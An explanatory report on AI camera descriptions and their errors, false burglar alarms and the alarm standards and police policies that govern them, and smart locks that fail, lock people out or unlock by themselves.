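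In the shotgun case, the first stage of the system apparently worked, since the event reached Gemini to be described. With an alert that read only "Person seen", the resident would have had to find out what the person was doing. The description "garden tool" is wrong and gives the resident a reason not to look, which in effect turns a correct detection into a false negative.

In most gardens, people carry rakes far more often than shotguns, so a model that calls every long, thin object a garden tool will usually be right. A model that was quicker to report guns would frighten many people who were only sweeping leaves. This is the base-rate problem from the first section, and more training alone may not remove it. A description could instead include the uncertainty, for example "a person carrying an unidentified long object", and leave the resident to check.

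### What Google has changed since the tests

Several of Google's changes closely match the reviewers' complaints. In November 2025 the company stopped describing clips in which the camera had detected only motion, and shortened the Home Brief. In December it announced improvements in telling cats from dogs at a distance, identifying animal colours in poor light and describing people whose faces the software had not recognised. Since June 2026, owners can tell Ask Home the name and type of their pets, which indoor cameras then use in descriptions. *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November Google made the edges of activity zones more precise on its newest wired cameras, to reduce alerts about cars and animals just outside the zones.

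Google's release notes give no error rates from before or after these changes, so it is hard to tell how much the changes helped. The Australian raccoon reports appeared about five months after the improvement for cats and dogs. Google warns that it generates the notes with Gemini's help and may have to correct them.

Wrong descriptions have had greater consequences since late May 2026, when descriptions became able to start automations. An owner types an event, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Person takes out the trash", and chooses what other devices should do when a camera sees it. A wrong description can switch on a light or start an announcement before anyone has read it. In the Australian household, a rule about raccoons would mostly react to cats. Google advises owners to name only things that the camera can see clearly and to use general words for people. It would also be sensible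 to choose actions that do no harm when the camera is wrong.

### Ring and Blink

Amazon, which owns two camera brands with similar features, introduced Video Descriptions for Ring in June 2025. Amazon (2025) presents them as a way to tell urgent activity from everyday activity with a glance at the phone. A falsely reassuring description does the most damage when owners use it this way. In Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras now have AI commentary*, a reviewer in Britain found the feature useful but sometimes wrong, especially on one camera. According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, the description is included when an owner shares a video, so a neighbour may read the mistake before watching the clip.

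Both brands also use AI to reduce the number of alerts. Ring combines similar alerts from one camera and has a separate feature for unusual events. Blink's version, which Amazon (2026) announced in June, compares the descriptions of several motion events within a short time and sends a single alert if they seem to belong to the same activity. This could spare people a dozen messages about somebody mowing the lawn. But because the grouping relies on these descriptions, errors in them can lead to missed or duplicate alerts. The system might send no alert for a second visitor whose description is nearly the same as the first's, or send two alerts for one person if it starts describing their leaf blower as a rake.

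### What a resident can correct

The most reliable remedy is to watch the clip while it is still available, which settles most questions about what happened in front of the camera. At the time of Gizmodo's review, Google kept events for six hours without a subscription, 30 days for $10 a month and 60 days for $20. Watching the clip corrects only the resident's belief and leaves the wrong description in the history.

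Owners can report an error to Google by opening the event, tapping thumbs down and answering some questions. Since November 2025, the app has also let people rate a specific face or report that the camera missed a familiar one. Google says the thumbs ratings help improve descriptions in general, but it does not promise to rewrite the one being rated. Neither Gizmodo nor 9to5Google describes a correction that changed later descriptions, so their tests offer no evidence that feedback helps the household that sends it.

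Correcting the assistant can produce odd results. When the man whom the summary had called Sarah questioned Gemini, it replied that he had said one day that it had invented Sarah and the next day that Sarah was really him, and added, "How can both of these things be true?" The software had apparently kept both corrections but treated them as contradictory. The report does not mention whether later summaries used the right name. Notes that an owner deliberately saves may work better. Google says that Gemini can use a saved note such as "our nanny's name is Alice" to search for Alice's face when asked about the nanny, and that saved details about pets reduce wrong identifications.

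Editing the face library addresses the cause of some wrong names more directly, because the software compares new faces with the pictures in that library. It can't help if a made-up name came from the language model.

Owners can switch Gemini's camera features off, either completely or for one camera. Basic alerts should remain, because Gizmodo's reviewer found that the camera handled everyday alerts well with or without a subscription. The owner loses accurate descriptions as well as wrong ones, and that camera's events disappear from the Home Brief. To stop the Home Brief entirely, owners must turn the features off for every camera, though they can silence its notification separately. Google offers these features only to adults with administrator rights in the app, so a housemate or guest who appears under a wrong name will probably have to ask somebody else to deal with it.

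### Whether false alerts teach people to ignore true ones

People tend to respond more slowly or less often to an alarm that has often been false. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the cry-wolf effect. The reaction can be reasonable, since most alerts about rare events are wrong, but it is dangerous because a real event gets the same response as the false ones.

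False camera alerts may do less than false sirens to make people ignore later warnings. A resident can check an alert without getting up, and the wording helps them decide which alerts to ignore. Someone whose dog is regularly reported as a cat can ignore the cat alerts and still open one about a stranger. The 9to5Google reviewer wrote that the mistakes were enough to cause a double-take, which suggests that they made him pay more attention. However, he had used the feature for only two weeks and was looking for things to write about.

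Even quick checks become a burden over time. At ten seconds per clip, 30 alerts a day take five minutes, or about 30 hours a year, and most of the clips will show the resident's own family. Many of the alerts that people learn to skip are accurate, such as "Ben sat on the couch", which the 9to5Google reviewer considered worthless. Accuracy alone would therefore not keep people reading, which is presumably why Ring advertises its unusual-event feature as a remedy for "notification fatigue". The Nest camera in Gizmodo's test also stopped sending alerts when it detected the same kind of event repeatedly within a short time. The reviewer liked this but could not adjust it or turn it off. Such filters reduce interruptions without making the remaining alerts more accurate, and a resident cannot easily tell when a filter has held back something important.

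Gizmodo's reviewer also received the kind of false alerts that produce the cry-wolf effect. The camera's alerts that the garage door had opened were often false. When the reviewer later did leave the door open, the app sent five alerts at five-minute intervals. Repetition gives an owner who disbelieves the first alert more chances to check, but if the app also repeated its false alerts, owners would probably lose trust in them sooner.

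## From a false alarm to a police call

A resident who is slow to enter the code for a monitored burglar alarm can set off a siren, then a phone call from a monitoring centre and, in some cities, a police visit. The alarm can be cancelled at every stage, but cancelling late involves more people and can cost money. Even with these safeguards, several police departments have found that at least 96% of the alarm calls they receive are false, and some no longer send officers unless there is evidence of a crime.

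### The first minute

Most American alarm panels take their timings from CP-01, a standard for reducing false alarms. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, began work on it in 1994, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control* (2007). The current edition is *ANSI/SIA CP-01-2019* (2019). Some local governments require CP-01 panels, including Montgomery County, whose *Alarm System Installation Standards* apply the rule to every new installation.

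| Stage | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exit delay: time to leave after arming the alarm | 60 seconds | 45 to 255 seconds |
| Entry delay: time to enter a code after opening the door | 30 seconds | 30 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Abort window: time between the siren and the signal to the monitoring centre | 30 seconds | 15 to 45 seconds |
| Cancel window: time after that signal in which disarming also sends a cancellation | 5 minutes | 5 minutes or more |

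The abort window delays only the signal to the monitoring station. The siren still sounds at once, according to NAPCO's *What is the Abort Delay security alarm system feature?*, alerting the resident before the station receives the signal.

The entry delay and abort window together must not exceed one minute, because a burglar gets the same amount of time as a resident. A front door therefore can't use the full ranges in the table. Its entry delay must be at least 30 seconds, which leaves at most 30 for the abort window. A 45-second abort window is possible only for sensors without an entry delay, such as one on a bedroom window. The entry delay can be at most 45 seconds, because the shortest abort window takes the other 15. Someone who walks slowly may need longer, and would do better to disarm the alarm with a remote control before opening the door.

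Fire alarms have no abort window, because a minute matters more in a fire than in a burglary. The panel reports smoke immediately, so a resident who burns toast can't stop the signal by reaching the keypad quickly.

### One false alarm from door to dispatch

Suppose a resident comes home at 6 pm, arms full of shopping, to a house whose alarm uses the default settings. The sequence below follows *How to set up the ANSI/SIA CP-01-2019 compliant system*, a guide from the alarm maker Ajax Systems.

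| Time | What happens | Effect of entering the code |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00:00 | The door opens and the siren unit starts to beep | The alarm never sounds |
| 6:00:20 | The beeps speed up for the last ten seconds | The same |
| 6:00:30 | The siren sounds and the abort window starts | The siren stops, and a long beep confirms that no signal went out |
| 6:01:00 | The panel alerts the monitoring centre | The panel sends a cancellation, and two long beeps confirm it |
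| 6:06:00 | The cancel window ends | The siren stops, but the centre may not receive a cancellation |

The resident puts down the bags, mistypes the code twice and gets it right at 6:02. By then the centre has had the alarm for a minute. The cancellation is enough if the operator has not yet called the police. Otherwise, the centre must call them again and try to stop the response.

In Montgomery County, alarm companies cancelled 24% of their requests for police, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Fewer officers went to false alarms, but dispatchers had more work because each cancellation was a second call to handle. Seattle charges the alarm company $30 if it cancels after officers have set out and $115 if they arrive and find a false alarm, according to the city's *Alarm System Monitoring*. The company may pass the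 fee on to the customer.

### Stopping an alarm before the siren

CP-01 also includes rules to prevent alarms that entering a code would not have stopped in time. If a resident arms the system to leave and then reopens the door to fetch something, the exit delay starts again. If nobody opens the door during the exit delay, the panel switches to a night mode, on the assumption that people are still inside.

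With cross zoning, two different sensors have to trip before the alarm sounds, so a curtain moving in front of one motion detector has no effect. The drawback is a missed alarm if a burglar trips only one sensor. On an Ajax system, that single detection produces neither a siren nor a signal. Another feature, which installers call swinger shutdown, switches a sensor off after it has caused a set number of alarms, usually two. This keeps a loose door contact from triggering police calls all night, but leaves the door unprotected until someone resets or repairs the contact.

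The Security Industry Association credits CP-01 panels with reducing false alarms in municipalities by as much as 90%, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Update to CP-01 False Alarm Standard Accounts for Mobile Device Interfacing*. That is unlikely to be the usual result. Seattle considered more than 98% of its alarm calls false in 2002. Cutting false calls by 90% from that level would leave about ten for every two real ones, so about 83% of calls would be false. In 2023, more than 96% of Seattle's alarm calls still had no confirmed crime. Older panels and changes in the burglary rate may explain part of the difference, but there is no sign of a tenfold improvement.

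### Duress codes

A duress code is for a resident who is being forced to switch off the alarm. It appears to disarm the system normally but also sends a silent call for help. On an Ajax system, the app and the sirens do not reveal this call, but the security company and the other users receive a warning.

This secrecy makes an accidental duress signal hard to correct. A resident who enters the code by mistake sees the system disarm as usual and has no reason to phone anyone. An operator also can't easily accept a calm "everything is fine" over the phone, because the person speaking may have an intruder beside them. Police departments that require evidence before responding to a burglar alarm generally exempt duress alarms, since someone under threat can't be expected to provide it.

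Under CP-01, the main protection is therefore to make the mistake less likely. The duress code is optional, and Ajax systems have none until somebody creates one. It must not match another user's code, and the panel must not derive it automatically from one. If every duress code were the normal code with the last digit raised by one, mistyping that digit could bring the police. Residents can still choose a similar code themselves, so a code that differs in several digits is safer.

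Panic buttons have a comparable safeguard. Ajax requires either a double press or two buttons pressed together. Mistakes still happen, and Seattle charges $230 for a false panic or duress alarm, twice its fee for a false burglar alarm.

### Calling more than one person

Under enhanced call verification, the operator at the monitoring centre must try at least two phone numbers, such as the owner's home phone and mobile, before calling the police. The people on the contact list are called keyholders because they can usually go to the house and let the police in.

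The second call helps because the first person is often in a meeting, asleep or driving. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that it reduces false calls to police by around 25 to 40%. Detroit adopted the practice in 2010 and saw a drop of nearly 35%, according to Police Magazine.

The operator still can't confirm by phone what is happening in the house. A keyholder on holiday may not know, and the operator then has to decide without their help whether to call the police. According to the policing guide, police cannot check whether companies make the second call, and some companies skip it because they fear liability if a burglary is in progress.

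Edmonton Police Service's *Enhanced Call Verification* describes a stricter version, in which officers go to an ordinary intrusion alarm only if a door, window or glass sensor and an indoor motion sensor have both tripped, and the alarm company has tried to call every keyholder. Requiring both sensors filters out a faulty door contact, but not a resident who walks in and forgets the code, because that person trips both sensors just as a burglar would. The company has to catch that mistake by phone, which is why Edmonton asks owners to name at least three keyholders and keep their numbers current.

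### Scoring the alarm

A call to the police used to include little more than an address and the sensor's name. The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), known as AVS-01, adds a level from 0 to 4 that describes the evidence behind the alarm.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No need for police | A keyholder confirms a mistake |
| 1 | An alarm and nothing else | A door sensor trips and nobody answers the phone |
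| 2 | A person is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent | Video of a stranger in the hall |
| 3 | A threat to property | Someone is breaking a window |
| 4 | A threat to life | A fight, or a weapon used to threaten someone |

Every burglar alarm starts at Level 1, and the operator raises or lowers the level as information comes in. At Levels 1 and 2, the operator phones the keyholders before the police. At Level 3, the operator may skip those calls if local rules and the instructions for that address allow it. At Level 4, the operator calls the police at once. Customers can't raise the level just by leaving instructions that their alarms are urgent.

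Level 2 is easy to misread because it means only that someone is there whom the centre cannot identify. That person may be a burglar, a new cleaner or a cousin who arrived early, so the operator should describe the evidence as well as pass on the number.

Centres that want to claim compliance need outside certification and must audit their own work at least every 90 days. If fewer than 80% of the alarm levels in the sample are accurate, the centre has to retrain staff or fix its software. Auditors judge accuracy by the information available when the alarm came in. If an operator saw an unknown man on video and chose Level 2, the level counts as accurate even if he turned out to be the owner's brother. The audit therefore measures how well operators apply the rules, not how many alarms were false.

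The standard can help only if police dispatchers use the levels. ADT, a large American alarm company, reports that it now scores every burglar alarm and is working with individual 911 centres to introduce the system. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine monitoring organisations that hold the certificate, including ADT and SimpliSafe.

### What the police figures count

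Police departments agree that most burglar alarms are false, but their percentages measure different things.

| City and year | Alarm calls | Share that counted as real | What the police counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2023 | About 13,000 | Under 4% | A confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report |
| Pittsburgh, 2023 | About 9,100 | 0.43% (39 calls) | A police report |
| Fremont, California, 2004 | About 7,000 | 0.17% (12 calls) | An actual burglary |

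The Seattle figure comes from the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, the Pittsburgh figure from CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false*, and the Fremont figure from *Verified Alarm Solutions Staffing Problems*. In 2016, Edmonton's police classified 96% of reported intrusion alarms as false. Toronto Police Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a figure of 97%.

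The true share of attempted break-ins is probably higher than the table shows, because an attempt may not lead to a report. A burglar may run when the siren starts and leave no trace, or an owner may decide that a scratched lock isn't worth reporting. Seattle's legal definition also counts a call as false if the alarm company cancels it, whatever set off the sensor.

Even if Pittsburgh had ten real incidents for every one that produced a report, about 96% of the calls would still be false. Seattle's police attribute most of their false calls to a homeowner or employee tripping a sensor. Old or failing equipment caused many of the others.

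Of Pittsburgh's 39 reports, six involved a real alarm, a break-in under way or a suspect nearby. The rest apparently gave officers little chance of catching anyone. The calls took nearly 4,200 staff hours, at an average of 13.5 minutes per unit, which works out to about two units per call. One address accounted for 81 calls.

Fees for false alarms have had mixed results. Seattle bills alarm companies because it believes higher fines for owners made no significant difference. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing found that reductions after a new fine tend not to last. However, Los Angeles cut its alarm calls by about half in 2005 by combining higher fines with suspension of service and required verification. In Halifax, Canada, police and fire services dealt with about 5,200 false alarms in 2025, according to haligonia.ca's *No more warnings*. Since September 2026, the city has charged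 owners from the first false alarm, at $50 for a small residential building and $300 for a business.

Whether police respond can also depend on a valid alarm permit, a requirement meant to discourage false alarms. CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026) reports that a burglar broke into a restaurant in November 2026 and set off the alarm, but police did not respond because the permit had expired.

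### The dispute over verified response

Under verified response, police answer a burglar alarm only when video, audio or a witness supports it. Panic and duress alarms are exempt. Seattle introduced the policy on 1 October 2024 and no longer sends officers because of a door or motion sensor alone. Pittsburgh's new policy is less strict, as officers still go to government buildings, medical facilities and other priority sites, and to homes where several sensors trip one after another.

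The main argument for the policy is that it saves police time. Alarm calls typically drop by around 90% in cities that adopt it, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Salt Lake City, which adopted it in 2000, gained the equivalent of five full-time officers and answered other calls faster. Fremont had spent 5,000 person-hours and $600,000 on its 7,000 alarms in 2004, or $50,000 for each of the 12 burglaries.

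The policy is still rare. Contavespi (2015) reports in *To Verify or Not to Verify* that Akron, Ohio, was only the 30th American city to adopt it, in a country with more than 18,000 police agencies. The alarm industry has defeated proposals in many other places. Its lobby group, the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, calls the policy "non-response". The group's director, Stan Martin, argues that burglars are deterred when they can't tell whether the police are around the corner or an hour away.

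VoterVoice's *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, an industry campaign page, also asks whether readers want to risk being among the 4% whose alarms are real. In Seattle that could mean up to about 520 calls a year. Some of these homes will have a camera or a witness, and the rest will have to pay for better equipment or a private guard, or go without. The coalition also complained in SDM (2025), a trade magazine, that Seattle's interim police chief had announced the change without public hearings or advice from the industry.

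Alarm companies have a stake in the outcome because a monitoring contract is easier to sell when it comes with a police visit, and police departments short of officers have one because they benefit from dropping thousands of calls. In Salt Lake City, at least, the companies' fears about sales do not seem to have come true. Industry representatives reported similar sales and higher revenue, because customers paid extra for verification.

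San Jose is the industry's best-known example of a city that abandoned verified response. It adopted the policy in December 2011 because it had too few officers, according to Gasulla (2012) in *San Jose PD Stops Responding to Unverified Alarms*. It later went back to answering unverified alarms, and Wolfe (2019), in *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries*, counts it as the 11th American city to drop the policy. The police chief's memo cited rising burglaries, which the city expected to increase by 17%.

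The timing does not suggest that verified response caused the rise, since the policy had already been in force for years. Something else probably changed. According to the memo, the department was also rebuilding and getting stronger, so the original reason for the policy was becoming less pressing. Detroit's police, by contrast, said that cities with verified response show no clear trend towards more burglaries. That is more relevant than one city's bad year, but it comes from a department defending its own decision. A proper test would compare burglaries before and after the change with those in similar cities that kept the old policy. The savings in police time are well supported, but without such a test the effect on burglary is unknown.

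Verified response also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. If duress alarms always bring the police and door sensors never do, a company could report a door sensor alarm as a duress alarm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore says the policy works only if such relabelling is banned. In Redlands, California, the ordinance *Verified Response Required* requires companies to keep their evidence. If a company deliberately destroys it, the law presumes that the verification was fraudulent unless the company shows otherwise.

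### Whether camera AI helps

Verified response increases demand for cameras, and software that recognises people could spare operators from watching every clip. ADT's customers can use person detection to show the operator what happened near a tripped sensor, which adds evidence about an existing alarm. They can also let the camera trigger the alarm itself, but this can add false alarms, since people walk past cameras far more often than burglars break in.

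Even a good person detector is limited as a check on alarms because it detects residents as well as burglars. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 alarms are burglaries, 600 come from residents or staff, and 390 go off in empty buildings. The software reports a person in 95% of the alarms where somebody is present and 2% of those where nobody is.

| Cause of alarm | Number | Software reports a person |
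|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 10 | 9.5 |
| Resident or employee | 600 | 570 |
| Nobody there | 390 | 7.8 |

The software removes nearly all of the alarms from empty buildings, but only 9.5 of the remaining 587 alarms are burglaries, so precision rises from 1.0% to just 1.6%. If phone calls then rule out 90% of the alarms caused by residents and employees, precision reaches about 13%. Most of that improvement comes from finding out who the person is, and a call to a keyholder may do that better than a more accurate detector.

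Checking alarms by audio has had the same problem. In reviews from 2006, police found that 80 to 96% of the alarms that operators had checked this way in London and three American areas were false. Those figures are old and concern human listeners, but they show that "verified" can mean only that somebody heard a noise.

AVS-01 gives software considerable influence over an alarm's level. An alarm can rise to Level 2 because software found a probable person in a video that no operator has watched. Software can also supply the evidence for Level 4, at which the operator calls the police without phoning the keyholders first. If software mistook a rake for a rifle, officers could arrive at a house expecting an armed intruder. An alarm could also be rated too low, because the standard accepts an automated finding of no threat as grounds for Level 0. In the previous section's test, Google's software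 called a shotgun a garden tool. An operator who relied on such a description might leave an alarm involving a gun at Level 2 or dismiss it.

The wrong camera descriptions of 2025 and 2026 give some reason for caution, but they came from consumer features and general models. A system built only to detect people after a sensor trips has an easier task. ADT's account includes praise from 911 managers but doesn't report how many of its Level 2 alarms were burglaries or how many real burglaries its software missed. Until a company or police department publishes such figures, the safest use of the software is to choose which clip an operator watches first and let a person decide whether to call the police or cancel the alarm.

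Police dispatchers are adopting AI too, mostly for other work. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) lists the priorities as transcribing calls, automating non-emergency calls and translating. The rules on alarms may change sooner. A committee of the International Association of Chiefs of Police is considering updates to its model alarm ordinance, which could require companies to match alarm levels with what officers found, according to Bosch (2026) in *SIAC Brings Alarm Industry Perspective to IACP Policy Discussions*. Under AVS-01, companies already have to keep records of each alarm for 12 months, including the version of any software that analysed the video.

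## Smart locks that will not open, or open by themselves

Most smart locks are ordinary deadbolts with a motor attached. If the motor or its electronics fail, residents can usually move the bolt by hand, with a key from outside or a knob from inside. But some newer locks have no keyhole, and people who open the door with their phones every day tend to stop carrying the key. A smart lock can also unlock when nobody is trying to come in.

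### What still works when a part fails

The bolt is a metal bar that slides out of the door into the frame. A person moves it by turning a knob on the inside, called the thumbturn, or a key in a cylinder on the outside. A smart lock adds a battery, a motor that moves the bolt, a radio that receives commands from a phone, and often a keypad. Many smart locks have a clutch that disconnects the motor, so a person turning the key or thumbturn doesn't also have to turn the motor's gears.

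*Smart Locks* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2016) examined five locks then on sale. All five had a keyhole on the outside and let people move the bolt by hand from the inside. They differed in how much they relied on the internet. The Danalock accepted Bluetooth commands from an offline phone, while Lockitron's servers had to check every request to its lock, so an outage could stop the owner from using the app.

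| Way to open the door | Dead battery | Broken motor | No internet | Bolt rubbing against the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (outside) | Works | Usually works | Works | May be too stiff to turn |
| Thumbturn (inside) | Works | Usually works | Works | May be too stiff to turn |
| External battery contacts or USB port | Restores power, but the resident still needs a code or phone | No help | No effect | No help |
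| Keypad | Fails | Fails | Usually works | Works if the motor is strong enough |
| App | Fails | Fails | Works over Bluetooth on many locks | Works if the motor is strong enough |

The key and thumbturn usually still work when the motor breaks, but on some locks they move the bolt through parts that the motor also uses. If one of those parts breaks, the motor, key and thumbturn all stop working. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one fault disables both the normal function and its backup. A dead battery can also cause one, since the keypad and the app's connection to the lock both need it.

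Makers plan for a dead battery in different ways. Schlage tells owners of its keypad deadbolts to use the mechanical key or else call a locksmith at their own expense. Samsung's brochure for its SHP-DH538 lock lists a 9-volt battery, not included, as backup power, so the owner has to buy one and keep it somewhere outside the locked door.

### Locked out

In 2026 the security writer Troy Hunt got home at 11 pm, after a 33-hour journey from Paris, and found the batteries in his smart lock dead. The lock had outside contacts for a 9-volt battery, but Hunt says in *Weekly Update 512* that the procedure did not work. He called a locksmith, who opened an ordinary lock on another door "in an alarmingly short time". Hunt owned keys to other doors of the house but had grown complacent and no longer kept one within reach.

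Hunt now advises people always to have a key and not to trust battery contacts. His own keys would presumably have worked, but he could not reach them. An owner may never try the contacts until the batteries die. Taking the batteries out while the door is open, and then trying the contacts, would reveal a fault before the owner has to rely on them.

A lock that works correctly can also keep its owner out. In iMore's *Don't lock yourself out of your smart home*, a writer describes fetching a parcel from her driveway while the door locked itself behind her. She had her car keys but no phone, watch or house key. From the car she could reach her phone inside the house over Bluetooth, but Siri would not open the door until someone unlocked the phone. She messaged her husband, who could have opened the lock from work, but the car could not show her his reply. She finally climbed through a kitchen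 window and ran to switch off the burglar alarm.

The rule that kept her out would also have stopped a car thief from opening her house, so it is hard to call the rule a mistake. She had no backup that she carried out of habit. She later spent 15 minutes looking for the key, put it on her key ring and turned off automatic locking.

Batteries may also run down much sooner than the six to 12 months that makers often advertise. Roman Pidnebennyi, a New York locksmith, writes in Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Lock Lessons from the Field* (2025) that one client had to change them every two to three weeks. He attributes most such cases to problems outside the batteries, such as a slightly misaligned bolt that makes the motor work harder each time.

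### Updates that change or disable a lock

Another of Pidnebennyi's clients took out the trash and could not get back in. An update had cut the auto-lock delay from 30 seconds to ten, and the client did not know. The lock was following its new setting, so there was no error to report. In a third home, an update at 3:12 am erased the lock's Wi-Fi settings. The green light stayed on as if the lock were still connected, and the client, locked out, blamed the phone.

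On 7 August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent its 6000i locks an update meant for the 7000i. Locks stopped working properly for more than 500 customers, about 200 of them Airbnb customers, according to Threatpost's *Smart Locks Bricked by Bad Update* (2017). The damaged locks could no longer connect to LockState's servers, so the company could not repair them with another update. Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update* reports that about 8% of the devices that received the update failed. Customers could post the back part of the lock to LockState for a repair that took five to seven days, or wait 14 to 18 days for a replacement.

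The locks had keyholes, and many owners could get in with the key. Gizmodo says the keypad was available too, but Threatpost describes the key as a substitute for it. The key only partly solved the problem for Airbnb hosts, who buy such locks so that guests can let themselves in with a code. The host usually has the key and may live in another city.

A worn part normally fails in one home at a time, but a bad update can disable hundreds of locks on the same day, when all the affected residents need the same support line. Makers can limit the damage by sending an update to a few locks first. Residents can write down their settings beforehand and check them afterwards, as Pidnebennyi recommends, but this only works if they know an update has happened.

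### Locked in

Being locked in is rarer than being locked out, and more dangerous, because a resident who is locked out can generally wait somewhere else. Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026) describes its writer's stay in a rental whose smart lock opened with a temporary PIN. The lock's motor lost its grip on the bolt, and then neither entering the PIN nor turning the catch on the inside moved the bolt. The guests could do little except pester the owner, who took more than 24 hours to accept that there was a problem and fix it. They got out because the flat was on the ground floor.

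The writer did not note the model, so we cannot tell whether one broken part disabled both the motor and the catch. A single case also cannot show how common such failures are. It does show that a working thumbturn matters more than any other fallback on the list, since the key, the contacts and usually the keypad are on the other side of the door. The escalation path was also poor, because only the owner could authorise a repair, and the owner was in no danger and had less reason to hurry.

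A thumbturn can also become useless gradually. Pidnebennyi tested a lock that worked perfectly from the app while its key was almost impossible to turn. The door frame had warped and was pressing on the bolt, but the motor was strong enough to overcome the friction. A household that always used the app would discover the problem only when the motor or battery failed and someone had to turn the bolt by hand. Testing the thumbturn and the key every few months with the door shut would catch this early. If either feels stiff, the door or the lock needs adjusting.

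Locks also wear out. According to Zhang (2026), in *新国标落地,千元档华为智能门锁 M2安全又好用*, China's new national standard for burglar-resistant locks, in force since 1 March 2026, sets minimum lifetimes of 30,000 openings and closings for grade A, 60,000 for grade B and 100,000 for grade C. At ten a day, a grade A lock would reach its minimum after about eight years and a grade C lock after about 27. Locks in large households or busy rentals would reach it sooner.

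### What exit rules require

The American model code for houses, which states and cities can adopt as law, requires that people be able to open the exit door from inside without a key or special knowledge or effort, according to Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *2021 IRC Means of Egress* (2024). A lock that asked for a PIN on the way out would break this rule, because a PIN is special knowledge. A deadbolt that needs a key on both sides would also break it.

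The International Code Council's *2021 International Building Code* (2021), which applies to larger apartment buildings among others, has the same requirement. It also requires a single motion to release every latch and lock on the door, with exceptions that include prisons and some doors with hand-operated bolts.

A thumbturn connected directly to the bolt meets the basic requirement even when the battery is dead. But a door that passed inspection when new can fail later, as the one in the rental apparently did. A second way out protects people if that happens. The US National Fire Protection Association's *Life Safety Code* accepts a window as the second way out if people can open it from inside without tools, keys or special effort and it leaves a clear opening of at least 5.7 square feet (about half a square metre).

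South Korea added a similar requirement to its standard for the locks themselves after a woman and her daughter-in-law died in a fire in Daegu in November 2005. People suspected that their digital door lock had malfunctioned. According to Technology & Standards' *디지털 도어록 안전성 대폭 강화*, about two million households used such locks at the time. In January 2006 the national standards agency made a manual opening device compulsory under the Korean industrial standard, so that an older person or a child could get out in an emergency. The amendment included a torque test for the device, which addresses the problem of thumbturns that are too stiff to use.

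The American provisions and the Korean amendment deal with leaving a home, so a lock could meet all of them and still have no mechanical way to get in.

### Doors that unlock by themselves

Automatic unlocking saves people from taking out a phone or key when they come home. August's app, described in the first section, stays in Away mode until the phone next comes near the lock, which may not be when the owner arrives. August's *How to Use Auto-Unlock for iOS* warns that if someone enters a large house through the garage, the front door may unlock minutes or hours later, when the phone comes within range.

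Ho and colleagues tested an August lock on the back door of an apartment. In each of ten trials, one of them left the area around the home and came back through the front door, and the back door unlocked. The phone's position was accurate and the owner had come home, but the app unlocked a door the owner did not want to use, so a better location signal would not have helped.

The lock maker Weiser requires the phone to travel at least 250 feet from the home and then return to within about 15 feet before the door unlocks, according to *My Auto-Unlock by Distance (Geofencing) does not work as expected*. This guards against small errors in the phone's position, but it would not have stopped the back door from opening, because that owner had actually gone out and returned.

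An automatic unlock that fails when the owner arrives can happen later, when it is unwanted. In the forum post *Wyze lock auto unlocked in the middle of the night*, the owner of a Wyze lock reports hearing the door unlock more than three hours after getting home. The auto-unlock feature had not been working for a day or two. August lists a missed connection on arrival among the causes of unexpected unlocking on its own locks, and something similar may have happened here. If so, an unlock command that expired a few minutes after the owner got home would have prevented it, though somebody would occasionally have to use a key.

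Some cases remain unexplained. In the forum post *Terrifying scenario*, the owner of an Ultraloq lock reports that its log for one February showed five unlocks attributed to the app, two of them while the owner was out. One happened during the night, and the door locked again at 1:45 am because the owner had set automatic locking to one minute. Without that setting, the door might have stayed unlocked until morning.

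Automatic locking therefore limits the harm from unwanted unlocking, but it also shut out the iMore writer and the client with the trash. A ten-second delay leaves a burglar little time to get in but locks out anyone who steps outside without a key. Extending the delay to ten minutes makes lockouts less likely but gives a burglar more time. A short delay suits households whose members carry a key.

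August's app also has a cautious default. If the phone restarts or the owner force-quits the app, the app can no longer detect whether the owner is home, so it returns to Home mode without unlocking anything. The owner then has to open the door another way, which is a smaller problem than a door that opens by itself. Owners receive a notification whenever the mode changes, so they can spot a wrong "Away" and correct it before going to bed.

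### Measuring distance more precisely

Requiring a touch can remove some of the guesswork from automatic unlocking. The Kevo lock in Ho and colleagues' study opened when somebody touched its outer face while an authorised phone or key fob was within Bluetooth range. That range was about ten metres, so a stranger's touch might open the door while the phone was indoors. To prevent this, the lock estimated which side of the door the phone was on. The researchers placed a device at six positions inside an apartment and tried to open the door ten times for each. The lock stayed shut all 60 times.

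If the 60 trials were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%. They probably weren't fully independent, since all of them used the same door. The layout of the home mattered far more than chance. When the researchers put the device in a room that projected forward beyond the door, the lock treated the device as being outside and opened in all ten trials. A household with that layout would have had the same fault every day, while its neighbours might never have seen it.

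Newer locks use ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distance by timing a signal. One device sends a pulse and the other replies. If the round trip takes $t_r$, of which the second device spends $t_p$ preparing its reply, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,(t_r - t_p)}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres, so the lock can distinguish a phone at the door from one across the room. Ho and colleagues considered timing of this kind in 2016, but the phones of the day lacked the hardware.

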